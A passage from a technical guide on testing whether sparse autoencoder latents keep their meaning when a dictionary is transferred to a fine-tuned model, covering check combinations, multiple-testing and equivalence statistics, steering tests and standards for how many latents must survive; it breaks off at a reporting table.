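The judge's errors are often systematic. In one of their prompts, Jiang and colleagues tell the judge to answer no when unsure. This lowers $H$ most for latents with abstract meanings, where doubtful cases are common. Detection scores can also be too low overall. Tian and colleagues report that most of the latents they examined with high sensitivity but low detection scores seemed to have a clear meaning. They attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test.

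The researcher has to rescore the old explanation in the source model with the same judge, prompt and passages as in the target model. A published score is not an adequate baseline. For example, an explanation might have a published score of 0.90 and score 0.74 in the target model. If it scores only 0.76 in the source model under the new test, nearly all of the difference comes from the change of test.

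Scoring both models on the same passages also reduces the sampling error in the difference between their scores. With 100 passages per score and scores of about 0.75, the difference has a standard error of about 0.06 if each model gets a separate sample. If the models share the passages and the latent's firings differ on only 10 of them, the standard error is about 0.03. The judge also has to read each passage only once, because the same answers are used for both models.

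Rescoring can also show that an explanation was never good enough to test. If it scores 0.58 in the source model and 0.57 in the target model, it barely predicted the latent's firings even in the source model, so the small difference is not evidence that the latent kept its meaning. The researcher can write a better explanation from the latent's firings in the source model and test that one in the target model.

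## Combining the checks into a verdict on each latent

A latent often passes some checks and fails others. Which ones it fails can point to a cause, and the cause determines whether to keep the label, write a new one based on when the latent fires in the target model, recalibrate the latent's threshold, or drop the latent from the analysis.

### Mixed results and their remedies

The table covers seven combinations. Its latent-scaling ratio measures how strongly the target model still uses the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent used to fire.

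| Result in the target model | Likely cause | Test that decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top examples, much higher frequency | The latent has broadened, or larger activations push it over its threshold | Normalise activation scale, then score the old explanation on any extra firings that remain | Recalibrate if the extra firings disappear; relabel if they remain and don't fit |
| Same frequency, little overlap in firings | The meaning has probably changed | Old explanation on passages where the latent fires in only one model | Relabel, or drop the latent if no new explanation scores well |
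| Different top examples, high overlap in firings | Only the order of the activations has changed | Old explanation at several activation levels | Keep the label |
| Silent, latent-scaling ratio near 1 | The encoder or threshold no longer fits | Pre-activations on the old firing tokens | Recalibrate if they are just below the threshold; otherwise refit the encoder |
| Silent, latent-scaling ratio near 0 | The feature has moved or disappeared | Linear probe on the target model | Drop the latent; if the probe succeeds, use the probe instead |
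| Newly dense | A constant offset, or a mixture of features | Frequency of the antipodal partner; old explanation scored token by token | Recalibrate for an offset; relabel or drop for a mixture |
| High overlap, but the old explanation scores poorly in both models | The label was already poor | New explanation from the source model's firings | Relabel, then repeat the check |

If a latent's extra firings still fit the old explanation, as a refusal latent's may in a chat model, the label needs no change.

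A latent whose encoder and decoder directions differ can also stop firing while the model still uses the decoder direction. Suppose an apostrophe latent has decoder direction (1, 0), encoder direction (1, −0.5) and a threshold of 0.5. An apostrophe in the source model gives the activation (2.0, 0.1), so the pre-activation is 1.95. If it gives (2.0, 3.6) in the target model, the pre-activation falls to 0.2 and the latent doesn't fire, although the activation's component along (1, 0) is still 2.0. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would make the latent fire on the apostrophe again, but also on an unrelated token at (0.3, 0.1), whose pre-activation is 0.25. Refitting the encoder direction is safer, but the latent then has to go through all the checks again.

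Recalibrating the threshold is enough if only the scale of the pre-activations has changed. The simplest method is to choose the threshold at which the latent fires equally often in both models. The latent then passes the frequency check automatically, so the researcher has to test its meaning with overlap or explanation scores, on text not used to set the threshold.

Recalibration can also do harm when the original shift was small. If the new threshold is based on 10 firings, the latent's true frequency will typically be off by about 30 percent from the intended one. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in spiking networks, whose units also fire above a fixed threshold. Re-estimating the network's normalisation from 2,000 samples helped only when pruning had removed more than about 40 percent of the weights. With less pruning, the noise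 in the new estimates outweighed the shift they corrected.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

Counting how often a latent fires takes far less compute than having a judge model read passages, so the counts can cover every latent and the judge model only some.

1. Run both models over the same text and count every latent's firings, with and without normalising activation scale.
2. Use the same paired record to compute the overlap and correlation for every latent.
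3. For latents that fell silent or became dense, compute latent-scaling ratios, inspect pre-activations and look for antipodal partners. Train a probe only where the ratio is near 0.
4. Rescore the old explanations of a sample of latents in both models.
5. Intervene in the target model on the latents that someone plans to use for steering.

Scoring explanations for all 65,536 latents of a dictionary on 100 passages each would take about 6.6 million judgements, while a sample of 500 latents would take 50,000. The sample should include latents that passed the checks that need little compute, to measure how often those checks miss a change in meaning. For example, a low number of dead latents is weak evidence that the latents have kept their meaning. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, only 0.5 percent of latents were dead with a frozen random decoder and 1 percent with a frozen random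 encoder, compared with 0.1 percent in a fully trained dictionary.

The sample should also cover the whole range of firing frequencies. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a protein model, first compared the most and least stable latents at matched frequencies and found no difference in interpretability. But the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no latent had a clear interpretation. The study then took 50 latents from each of three frequency groups.

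### Testing 65,536 latents at once

A test at the 5 percent level flags 5 percent of unchanged latents by chance. If none of the 65,536 latents in a dictionary had changed, the test would still flag about 3,280 of them.

The strictest correction divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests, giving about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5 percent, but the test misses many real changes. By the coin-toss argument for firings on identical text, a latent that stops firing must have fired at least 6 times in the source model for the change to be significant at the 5 percent level, and at least 22 times at the corrected level.

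The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false flags among the flagged latents to a chosen value $q$. Each latent has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the latent had not changed. The researcher sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q$$

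The procedure then flags the latents with the $k$ smallest p-values. If $q$ is 5 percent and $k$ turns out to be 6,554, a tenth of the dictionary, the cut-off is 0.005. At that cut-off, chance alone would flag at most about 328 unchanged latents, which is 5 percent of the 6,554 flagged.

However, a statistically significant effect can still be small. In the Boltz-1 study, a judge saw four sequence windows that activated a latent and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out, which guessing achieves 20 percent of the time. With 42 trials, the median in the study, 14 correct answers are enough to beat chance in a one-sided test, even though the judge is then wrong two times out of three. Of 141 latents, 61 beat chance at the 5 percent level, but the study based its results on a stricter requirement of 50 percent accuracy.

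### Testing for sameness

A latent that a test does not flag may still have changed. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that there is too little data to detect one. Rare latents have the least data, so a rule that passes every unflagged latent would pass them most easily, whether or not they had changed.

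A test also cannot confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* notes. An exact zero is implausible for a fine-tuned model anyway. When Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on sentence pairs, the average cosine similarity between the old and new latents at layer 22 fell to 0.74 after only 400 training examples.

An equivalence test asks instead whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the smallest such difference in advance, then running two one-sided tests, one for a rise of that size and one for a fall. For a latent's log frequency ratio $r_i$ and a tolerated difference $\delta$, the latent passes at the 5 percent level if

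$$|r_i| + 1.645\,\text{SE}(r_i) < \delta$$

This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for $r_i$ to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The table shows three latents with $\delta$ = 1, which allows a firing frequency between half and double the original. The table assumes independent firings and separate samples of text.

| Firings in source and target model | 90 percent interval for the ratio | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
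|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.54 to 2.3 | No significant difference | Undecided |
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 1.02 to 1.18 | Significant difference | Same within the tolerance |
| 1,000 and 3,000 | 2.8 to 3.2 | Significant difference | Changed beyond the tolerance |

The ordinary test flags the harmless rise from 1,000 to 1,100 firings but passes the latent with counts of 10 and 11, whose true frequency could have more than doubled. With more data, the test flags even smaller harmless changes. *Sensei*, a method for planning studies of cell types, gives the example of a 0.01 percent change in a cell type's proportion, which becomes significant with enough samples.

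A stricter tolerance requires more firings. For an 80 percent chance of passing, an unchanged latent needs about 36 firings in each model if the tolerance is a factor of 2, about 100 if it is 1.5, and about 340 if it is 1.25. Latents with too few firings should count as undecided.

The tolerance should depend on how large a change matters in practice. In studies of back pain, researchers use 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because patients who improve by that much report feeling slightly better. No such standard exists for latents. Someone who uses a latent as a detector could base the tolerance on how many extra false alarms they would accept. For a general comparison, the differences that ordinary further training causes in a control model are a reasonable guide.

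For overlap and explanation scores, only a fall counts against the latent, so one bound is enough. Suppose the researcher tolerates a drop of 0.05 in the old explanation's score. If the researcher tests both models on the same 100 passages and the latent's firings differ on 10 of them, the standard error of the drop is about 0.032. The latent would then fail even if the observed drop were zero, because 1.645 × 0.032 is 0.052, more than the tolerated 0.05. With 400 passages and the same share of differences, the latent passes if the observed drop is below about 0.024.

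An unchanged latent is more likely to fail when it must pass several checks. If four independent checks each pass 90 percent of unchanged latents, only 66 percent pass all four. The researcher should therefore set the cut-offs together, by applying the complete rule to the control model too, instead of setting each one separately.

### Reading a latent and writing to it

The checks on text test whether a latent fires when its feature is present. Steering changes the latent's activation, and a latent that works for detecting its feature may not work for steering, or vice versa.

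*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) compared the two roles with scores based on the tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score how well they match the latent's effect on generated text. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

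*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found the opposite failure, in which a latent points in a feature's direction but never fires when the feature is present. Bal built a tiny artificial model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. He trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on it, one with $k$ = 4 that worked well and one with $k$ = 13 that was deliberately poor. He then matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted the match as successful if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

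According to the audit's abstract, up to 77 percent of successfully matched features in the poor dictionary were causally inert (the matched latent never fired for them). This overstates the result, because the 77 percent is 17 of all 22 features, and only one of those 17 had reached a similarity of 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over randomness, the matched latent never fired for 3 of 18 successfully matched features in the poor dictionary and 2 of 22 in the good one. The exact rates are not very reliable, since the number of successful matches in the poor dictionary rose from about 2 to 18 between the two experiments.

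Each of the five remaining failures occurred because the artificial model represented two features in opposite directions along one line and the dictionary learned a single latent for both. In the good dictionary, for example, latent 78 fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, although its direction was almost exactly opposite to feature 8's, with a similarity of −0.9997. The latent therefore could not detect feature 8, and setting it to zero had no effect on that feature. It could still steer feature 8, because setting it to a negative value raised feature 8 in the output 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

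Bal also tested a published dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small. Real models have no list of true features, so for each of 83 concepts he wrote eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose similarity to that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents didn't fire on any of the eight prompts containing its concept. One such case in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to 58 percent. Eight prompts are also too few to rule out that the latent fires on its concept, since a latent that fires on 30 percent of such prompts would miss all eight about 6 percent of the time.

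These experiments involve no transfer, so they can't show how often transferred latents fail. But they do show why a matching decoder direction is not enough to establish that a latent has kept its meaning, and with a frozen dictionary the directions always match because both models use the same decoder. Bal recommends testing a latent separately for monitoring and for steering, and repeating the tests whenever the dictionary is retrained. For a transferred latent, the steering test involves adding its decoder direction in both models and comparing how their outputs change.

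Testing interventions on groups of latents takes fewer tests than intervening on each latent separately. Minder and colleagues split 3,176 latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder into two halves by how chat-specific they were, then added each half to the base model's activations. At the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 percent. A group result doesn't show which latents have the effect, so a latent intended for steering still needs its own test.

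### Latents that drop out in longer phrases

A verdict may also hold only for the kind of text that the researcher tested. *Beyond a Bag of Features*, published in August 2026, examined this within single models. It compared the latents active on a noun with and without an adjective, such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", in otherwise identical short sentences. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the noun's latents to stay active and the adjective to add others.

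Adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns typically deactivated 20 to 60 percent of the noun's original latents. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and losses tended to be higher in later layers. This happened in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. A fixed limit on the number of active latents cannot be the main cause, because most of the dictionaries had no such limit. On artificial activations built by adding known features together, sufficiently wide dictionaries mostly kept the expected latents.

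A latent could disappear even if the model had kept the feature. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active when the researchers applied the same dictionary to earlier layers. On the noun, about 80 percent of these had pre-activations near zero, so the activation no longer pointed clearly along their encoder directions but did not oppose them either. In Mistral-7B, nearly all had clearly negative pre-activations.

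Some of the losses may be correct behaviour. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. The study also covers only adjectives and nouns, so its percentages may not apply to other text.

A transferred latent may behave similarly in both models on short, simple phrases but differently on the longer prompts people use. Suppose a tool latent fires on 90 percent of bare tool names in both models. With two adjectives added, it fires on 60 percent in the source model and 25 percent in the target model. The 30-point drop in the source model is a limitation the latent already had, but the further 35-point drop in the target model is a failure of the transfer. A test on bare tool names would have missed this failure, so the comparison should include phrases and prompts as complex as those on which people will use the latent.

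## How many latents must survive for the dictionary to count as the same feature set

There seems to be no agreed threshold for how many latents must keep their meaning for the dictionary as a whole to count as the same feature set. Researchers who compare dictionaries do set a cut-off for a single pair of latents, often a cosine similarity of 0.7 between their directions.

Some papers report a share of latents without setting a pass mark. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) calls a latent *shared* if its similarity to its partner in another dictionary reaches the cut-off and an *orphan* if it doesn't. Its Shared Feature Ratio is the proportion of shared latents. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then takes the mean similarity of the pairs. TopK dictionaries trained on language-model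 activations reached about 0.80, which the paper presents as attainable rather than required.

When the mean similarity is 0.80, the share of latent pairs that pass a cut-off of 0.7 can vary widely. If every pair has a similarity of 0.80, all of them pass. If half the pairs are at 1.00 and half at 0.60, only 50 percent pass.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* concludes that its dictionary preserves the meanings of latents across models, without setting a standard for how many must survive. Its evidence is the top examples of two latents out of 32,768 and an overlap of about 0.6 between the models' active latents.

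### Which latents to count

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 1,000 were dead in the source model. Of the 9,000 live ones, 5,400 pass, 1,350 fail, and 2,250 fire too rarely to judge. The pass rate is 54 percent of all latents, 60 percent of live latents, or 80 percent of latents that could be judged.

The 54 percent is misleading because it counts dead latents, which had no label to lose. The 80 percent is right for the whole dictionary only if the undecided latents survived as often as the others, which is uncertain because they are mostly rare. The share of live latents that survived would be 60 percent if all the undecided ones had failed and 85 percent if all had passed. It is best to report this range along with the three counts.

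The result also depends on how the researcher combines the checks. Suppose there are four, and 90 percent of latents pass each one. The share that passes all four depends on whether the same latents fail each time:

| Spread of the failures | Latents that pass all four checks |
|---|---|
| The same latents fail every check | 90% |
| Failures on different checks are independent | 66% |
| No latent fails more than one check | 60% |

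In general, if a share $q_j$ passes check $j$, the share that passes all of them lies between

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_j(1-q_j)\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_j q_j$$

Some latents will probably fail more than one check. A latent that stops activating, for example, fails the frequency, overlap and explanation checks. The four separate pass rates do not determine how many latents pass every check, so the researcher has to count those latents directly.

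A more lenient rule can change the result as much as a different model would. If failures are independent, requiring a latent to pass three of the four checks instead of all four raises the pass rate from 66 to 95 percent. But the checks are not interchangeable. A latent that fires equally often in both models but on different text should fail, even if the overlap check is the only one it doesn't pass.

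### Correcting for the ceiling and the floor

With the reference ceiling from a control comparison and the chance floor from random pairs, a researcher can estimate how many latents really kept their meaning. Suppose a share $s$ did and passes at the ceiling rate $c$, while the rest pass at the floor rate $f$. The observed pass rate is then

$$r = s\,c + (1-s)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

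With a pass rate of 60 percent, a ceiling of 80 percent and a floor of 5 percent, the corrected rate is (60 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 73 percent. Without the correction, we would count many latents as changed when they had only failed the way unchanged latents often do.

The formula assumes that a latent with a changed meaning passes only by chance, but many changed latents will still respond to some of their old text and pass more often. If they pass 25 percent of the time instead of 5, the corrected share falls from 73 to 64 percent. The corrected share would also fall, to 65 percent, if changed latents passed 5 percent of the time but some meanings had changed in the control model too, and the true ceiling for unchanged meanings was 90 percent instead of 80.

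A single correction for the whole dictionary can also hide a difference between rare and frequent latents. Suppose half the latents are rare, with a ceiling of 60 percent, and half are frequent, with a ceiling of 100 percent. Both groups have a floor of 5 percent and an observed pass rate of 60 percent. Correcting each group separately gives 100 percent for the rare latents and 58 percent for the frequent ones. The rare latents reached their ceiling, so all the real losses are among the frequent ones.

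Comparing the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most, gives a stricter floor than random pairs of latents, because it includes the overlap that the data alone can produce. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text and found that between 26 and 59 percent of their directions matched at a similarity of 0.7. The study also compared principal components, of which at most 15 percent matched, with a median of 1 percent.

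### Counting latents or counting firings

A plain pass rate gives every latent the same weight. More generally, if $s_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the weighted share is

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the share of latents that pass. Setting $w_i$ to the latent's firing frequency gives the share of firings that belong to passing latents. Setting $w_i$ to the latent's *energy*, the mean of its squared activation, also accounts for how strongly it fires.

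The surviving shares of latents, firings and energy (squared activation) can differ widely. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents and an L0 of 100, meaning that 100 latents are active on an average token. If 1,000 of the latents each fire on 5 percent of tokens, they account for half of all firings. If these 1,000 fail, 90 percent of latents survive but only 50 percent of firings. If they also fire twice as strongly as the others, only 20 percent of the energy survives. Fine-tuning can concentrate its effects in this way, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' study of mathematics training.

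Rare latents cause the opposite problem in an unweighted count. *SharedSAE* (2026) found that two of the per-latent statistics for SPARC, another dictionary shared between models, had medians of exactly zero. Some pairs of models used 15,000 to 31,000 latents, two to four times as many as the other pairs. Most of these latents fired rarely and scored zero, and there were enough of them to determine the overall median.

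Weighting can also change the answer to a research question. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compared dictionaries from different random starts using *optimal transport*. Each latent gets an amount of mass equal to its share of the dictionary's energy, and the method finds a cheap way to move this mass onto the latents of the other dictionary. Moving mass between latents $j$ and $k$ costs

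$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1-\rho_{jk})$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is 1 if their activations are proportional and 0 if they never fire together. The total cost measures how much the two dictionaries differ. For a tiny model trained on children's stories, they tested whether this cost was higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. With energy weights the difference was 15 standard errors, but with equal weights it was only 1.5. They note that the two calculations measure different quantities, so this does not show that energy weighting is the better test.

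Low-energy latents contributed a large share of the cost even under energy weighting. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents by energy in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the cost, while the weakest, which held only a tenth, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. So low-energy latents must have differed much more between training runs than high-energy ones.

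### The error from a sample of latents

Scoring explanations is expensive, so the pass rate often comes from a sample. If $n$ randomly chosen latents have a pass rate $r$, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For 200 latents and a pass rate of 80 percent, this is 5.5 percentage points. Halving it takes 800 latents.

Correcting for the ceiling and floor increases the margin of error. Suppose the 60 percent pass rate and the 80 percent ceiling each come from a separate sample of 200 latents, and the 5 percent floor is known precisely. The corrected share of 73 percent then has a margin of about 10.5 points, so the true value could be between 63 and 84 percent. Samples of this size could not show whether the dictionary met a standard of 80 percent.

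Weighting by firings also makes an estimate from a random sample less precise. If 20 of 200 sampled latents account for half of all their firings, the weighted share is about as uncertain as an unweighted share from only 72 latents. A weighted share of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The researcher can avoid this by sampling latents with probability proportional to their firing frequency. The unweighted pass rate then estimates the share of firings that come from passing latents, and all 200 latents count equally.

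These formulas account only for error from the choice of latents. The choice of text adds error that affects many latents at once, because one unusual document can change all their scores. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore resample whole documents and recompute everything each time. Even so, when they simulated rare documents with a large influence on the result, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

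### How many latents two training runs share

One possible yardstick is the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of different SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

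The two runs shared only 30 percent of their roughly 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent of their 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M. An earlier post by EleutherAI, both researchers' group, gave 53 percent for Pythia-160M with the same dictionary size and cut-off, so even this baseline is not very consistent. EleutherAI chose a cut-off of 0.7 because it excluded over 99 percent of the latents for which the two pairings disagreed. The choice is therefore based on how reliably latents pair up, not on evidence that their meaning changes at 0.7.

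Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap between runs fell when they increased the number of latents or the number active per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries shared more latents than TopK ones. Even when they compared nine runs instead of two, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any other run. A latent missing from a second run can still have an accurate label, as did one for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations.

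*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often each latent reappears across training runs, using 96 TopK dictionaries trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52 percent of latents were *stable*, meaning they had a counterpart in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were *unstable*, with a counterpart in at most 5 percent. Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction, even when four times as many were removed.

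Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, together they covered much the same subspace every time, so they were not random noise. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which some true features shared a plane. Many pairs of directions span the same plane, and each training run produced a different pair. Latents for features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time, while latents for the other features almost always did. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

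In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M and measured each latent's *crowding*, the average similarity between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82 percent of the time. Using firing frequency instead picked out the stable one only 61 percent of the time, and a classifier that combined crowding, frequency and four other statistics did so 87 percent of the time.

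Latents in crowded regions were more stable across training runs than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave training more choice. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the agreement was best in the most crowded regions. This suggests that crowded latents weren't just finding similar directions in another run by accident. Nobody seems to have tested whether crowding also predicts which latents survive a transfer to another model.

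One-to-one matching may also understate how much two runs have in common. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) expresses each direction in one dictionary as a combination of a few directions in another. It uses these *sparse maps* to translate an attribution graph from one training run to another. An attribution graph estimates how each latent at one layer affects the latents at the next. On a scale where 1 is a perfect translation and an empty graph scores 0, sparse maps scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching 0.22. A single counterpart could fit only 20 percent of decoder directions.

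Much of the translated graph disappeared when Li kept only the latents active in each run. The score on the source run's active latents fell from 0.85 to 0.47. He then restored some of the other run's inactive latents. Restoring the 10 percent closest to the TopK cut-off recovered 73 percent of the loss, while restoring a random 10 percent recovered 11 percent. The two runs therefore shared more structure than their lists of active latents suggested.

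### Why transfer needs a different yardstick

The experiments with random starts compare different dictionaries on the same model, whereas moving a frozen dictionary applies the same dictionary to a different model. The latents do not have to be found again after the move, because latent 4,071 in the source model is still latent 4,071 in the target model.

The two percentages come from different tests, so a 60 percent pass rate after a transfer does not mean the transfer is twice as good as retraining on Llama 3 8B, where two runs shared 30 percent of their latents. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, a frozen dictionary would always score 100 percent, since every direction matches itself. But Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, even in dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly. The rule would therefore miss latents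 that change meaning after a transfer.

The results on random starts are useful when a researcher trains a new dictionary on the target model and counts how many of the old latents reappear. If only 30 percent do, fine-tuning may have changed nothing, because a second dictionary trained on the source model from a different random start might also have shared only 30 percent. The right ceiling for the count is the overlap between two such dictionaries for the source model.

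The starting weights must also be comparable. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, so matches between them may partly reflect their shared start. An adapted dictionary begins with the old weights, so a suitable control is to train the old dictionary further on the source model's own activations, for the same number of tokens, and count how many latents keep their meaning.

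### A fixed share of latents

The simplest standard is that a fixed share of live latents, such as 90 percent, must survive. Researchers can use it to compare transfers if they apply the same checks and ceiling. It also suits someone who wants to know whether relabelling a whole dictionary is worth the effort.

A 90 percent threshold is arbitrary. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, it allows about 6,550 wrong labels. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many latents an analysis uses. One randomly chosen latent has a 90 percent chance of being labeled correctly, but the chance that ten are all labeled correctly is only 35 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require about 99.5 percent of the dictionary's labels to be correct.

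The share of latents that survive also depends on how the dictionary divides up the text. If one dictionary has 20 latents for legal language and another of the same size has 2, losing legal language lowers the share ten times as much for the first, even when the target model is the same.

### A share weighted by firings

Weighting each latent by how often it fires suits someone who reads the labels of active latents on ordinary text. If 95 percent of firings come from latents that kept their meaning, about 95 percent of the labels that person sees will be as reliable as before.

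This standard gives almost no weight to rare latents, which can be the most important ones. Suppose a latent for instructions on making a weapon fires on one token in 100,000 in a dictionary with an L0 of 100. It accounts for one in ten million firings, so losing it would not visibly change any realistic score. Conversely, a few dense latents can determine the result, even though some of them may never have had a fixed meaning.

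If latents are weighted by how often they fire, the share that survives also depends on which model the frequencies come from. With the target model's frequencies, a latent that stops firing in that model has zero weight, so its loss is not counted. With the source model's frequencies, a latent that rises from 0.1 to 30 percent of tokens keeps its small weight, even though people would now see its wrong label far more often. Researchers should therefore calculate the share with both sets of frequencies.

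### The latents that a given use needs

A third standard requires only that the latents needed for a particular purpose survive. Someone who uses 12 refusal latents to monitor a chat model does not need the other 65,524 to work. With only 12 to test, they can check each latent on many passages and run interventions in the target model, which would be impractical for the whole dictionary.

The purpose also determines which failures are tolerable. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever any of the 12 latents fires, a single latent that has become dense makes it useless. If a latent no longer fires, the monitor misses only the refusals that the other 11 do not detect. If the monitor averages the 12 activations instead, it may still work after either failure.

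The researcher has to name the latents before testing them. Otherwise, they could test 500 latents, keep the 12 with the best scores and report that all 12 passed, even though some passed by luck. The standard does not help in exploratory work, where nobody knows beforehand which latents will matter, and it does not justify any claim about the dictionary as a whole.

For most practical purposes, this is still the best standard because it bases the required number of latents on a decision that depends on them. The other standards set a percentage with no explanation of what goes wrong if the dictionary falls short of it.

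### The same subspace

The last option is to check whether a group of latents still covers the same subspace, without requiring each latent to keep its meaning. The results on unstable latents and Li's sparse maps support this option for dictionaries from different training runs, because these can contain the same information in different combinations. This option would suit someone who trains a probe on many latents together or removes a whole concept from the model.

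Gupte and colleagues describe how to measure the cost of an outdated subspace for a linear autoencoder. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the projection onto the old subspace, $P_{\text{new}}$ the projection onto the best subspace of the same size for the target model, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the target model's activations. The additional reconstruction error from keeping the old subspace is

$$\text{tr}\big[(P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma\big]$$

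Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the autoencoder keeps one. If the target model's activations have a variance of 1 along the old direction and 3 along the other, the old subspace leaves out a variance of 3 and the best one leaves out 1, so the old subspace loses 2 more than necessary. This extra loss is zero if the old direction is still the best one.

Meeting this standard is weak evidence that the labels still hold, because each label describes a single latent. If the apostrophe and bracket latents swap meanings, they still span the same subspace, but both labels are wrong. A whole dictionary can also meet the standard trivially. The directions of 16,384 latents will normally span all of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, whatever the target model does. The comparison is informative only for smaller groups, such as all the latents for legal language.

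### Partial invariance in translated tests

Psychologists have a similar problem when they translate a questionnaire. Some questions may not work the same way in the new language, and researchers have to decide whether people's scores are still comparable. In the usual model, the answer of person $p$ to question $j$ in language $g$ is

$$x_{pj} = \tau_j^{g} + \lambda_j^{g}\,\eta_p + \varepsilon_{pj}$$

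Here $\eta_p$ is the trait, such as depression. The loading $\lambda_j^g$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, the intercept $\tau_j^g$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and $\varepsilon_{pj}$ is random error. The questions are *invariant* if their loadings and intercepts are the same in both languages. If one question in ten has an intercept that is 1 point higher in translation, equally depressed people will average 0.1 points more per question in that language.

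*Testing for the Equivalence of Factor Covariance and Mean Structures* (Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén, 1989) argues that a comparison can still be valid when some questions fail the invariance test. Under this *partial measurement invariance*, the researcher gives the failed questions separate loadings or intercepts in each language and keeps the others equal. Psychologists have not settled on one threshold. *Assessing Measurement Invariance in Cross-National Consumer Research* (Steenkamp and Baumgartner, 1998) requires at least two invariant questions per trait. *Testing for Factorial Invariance in the Context of Construct Validation* (Dimitrov, 2010) suggests that letting less than 20 percent of the parameters differ is usually acceptable. If ten questions measure one trait, up to eight could fail under the first rule but only about one under the second.

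A questionnaire is only partly comparable to a dictionary because its questions all measure the same trait. If two of ten questions about depression fail, the other eight can still measure it. Latents mostly stand for different features, so eight working latents for legal terms cannot replace a failed latent for refusals. The closest parallel to a questionnaire is a score built from several latents for one concept, such as the monitor that averages 12 refusal latents.

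Comparing depression scores between a questionnaire and its translation requires some questions that the researcher can trust to work the same way in both languages. If translation raises the score on every question by 1 point, the result looks the same as a real difference in depression. Similarly, if all 12 refusal latents fire more often in the target model, that model may refuse more often, or its activations may just be larger. The researcher needs outside evidence, such as a count of actual refusals, to distinguish the two.

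### A form for reporting results

No single percentage suits every purpose, so a report should give readers enough information to apply their own standard. The form below shows results for a hypothetical transfer.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Models, layer and route | Base to chat model, layer 12, frozen dictionary |
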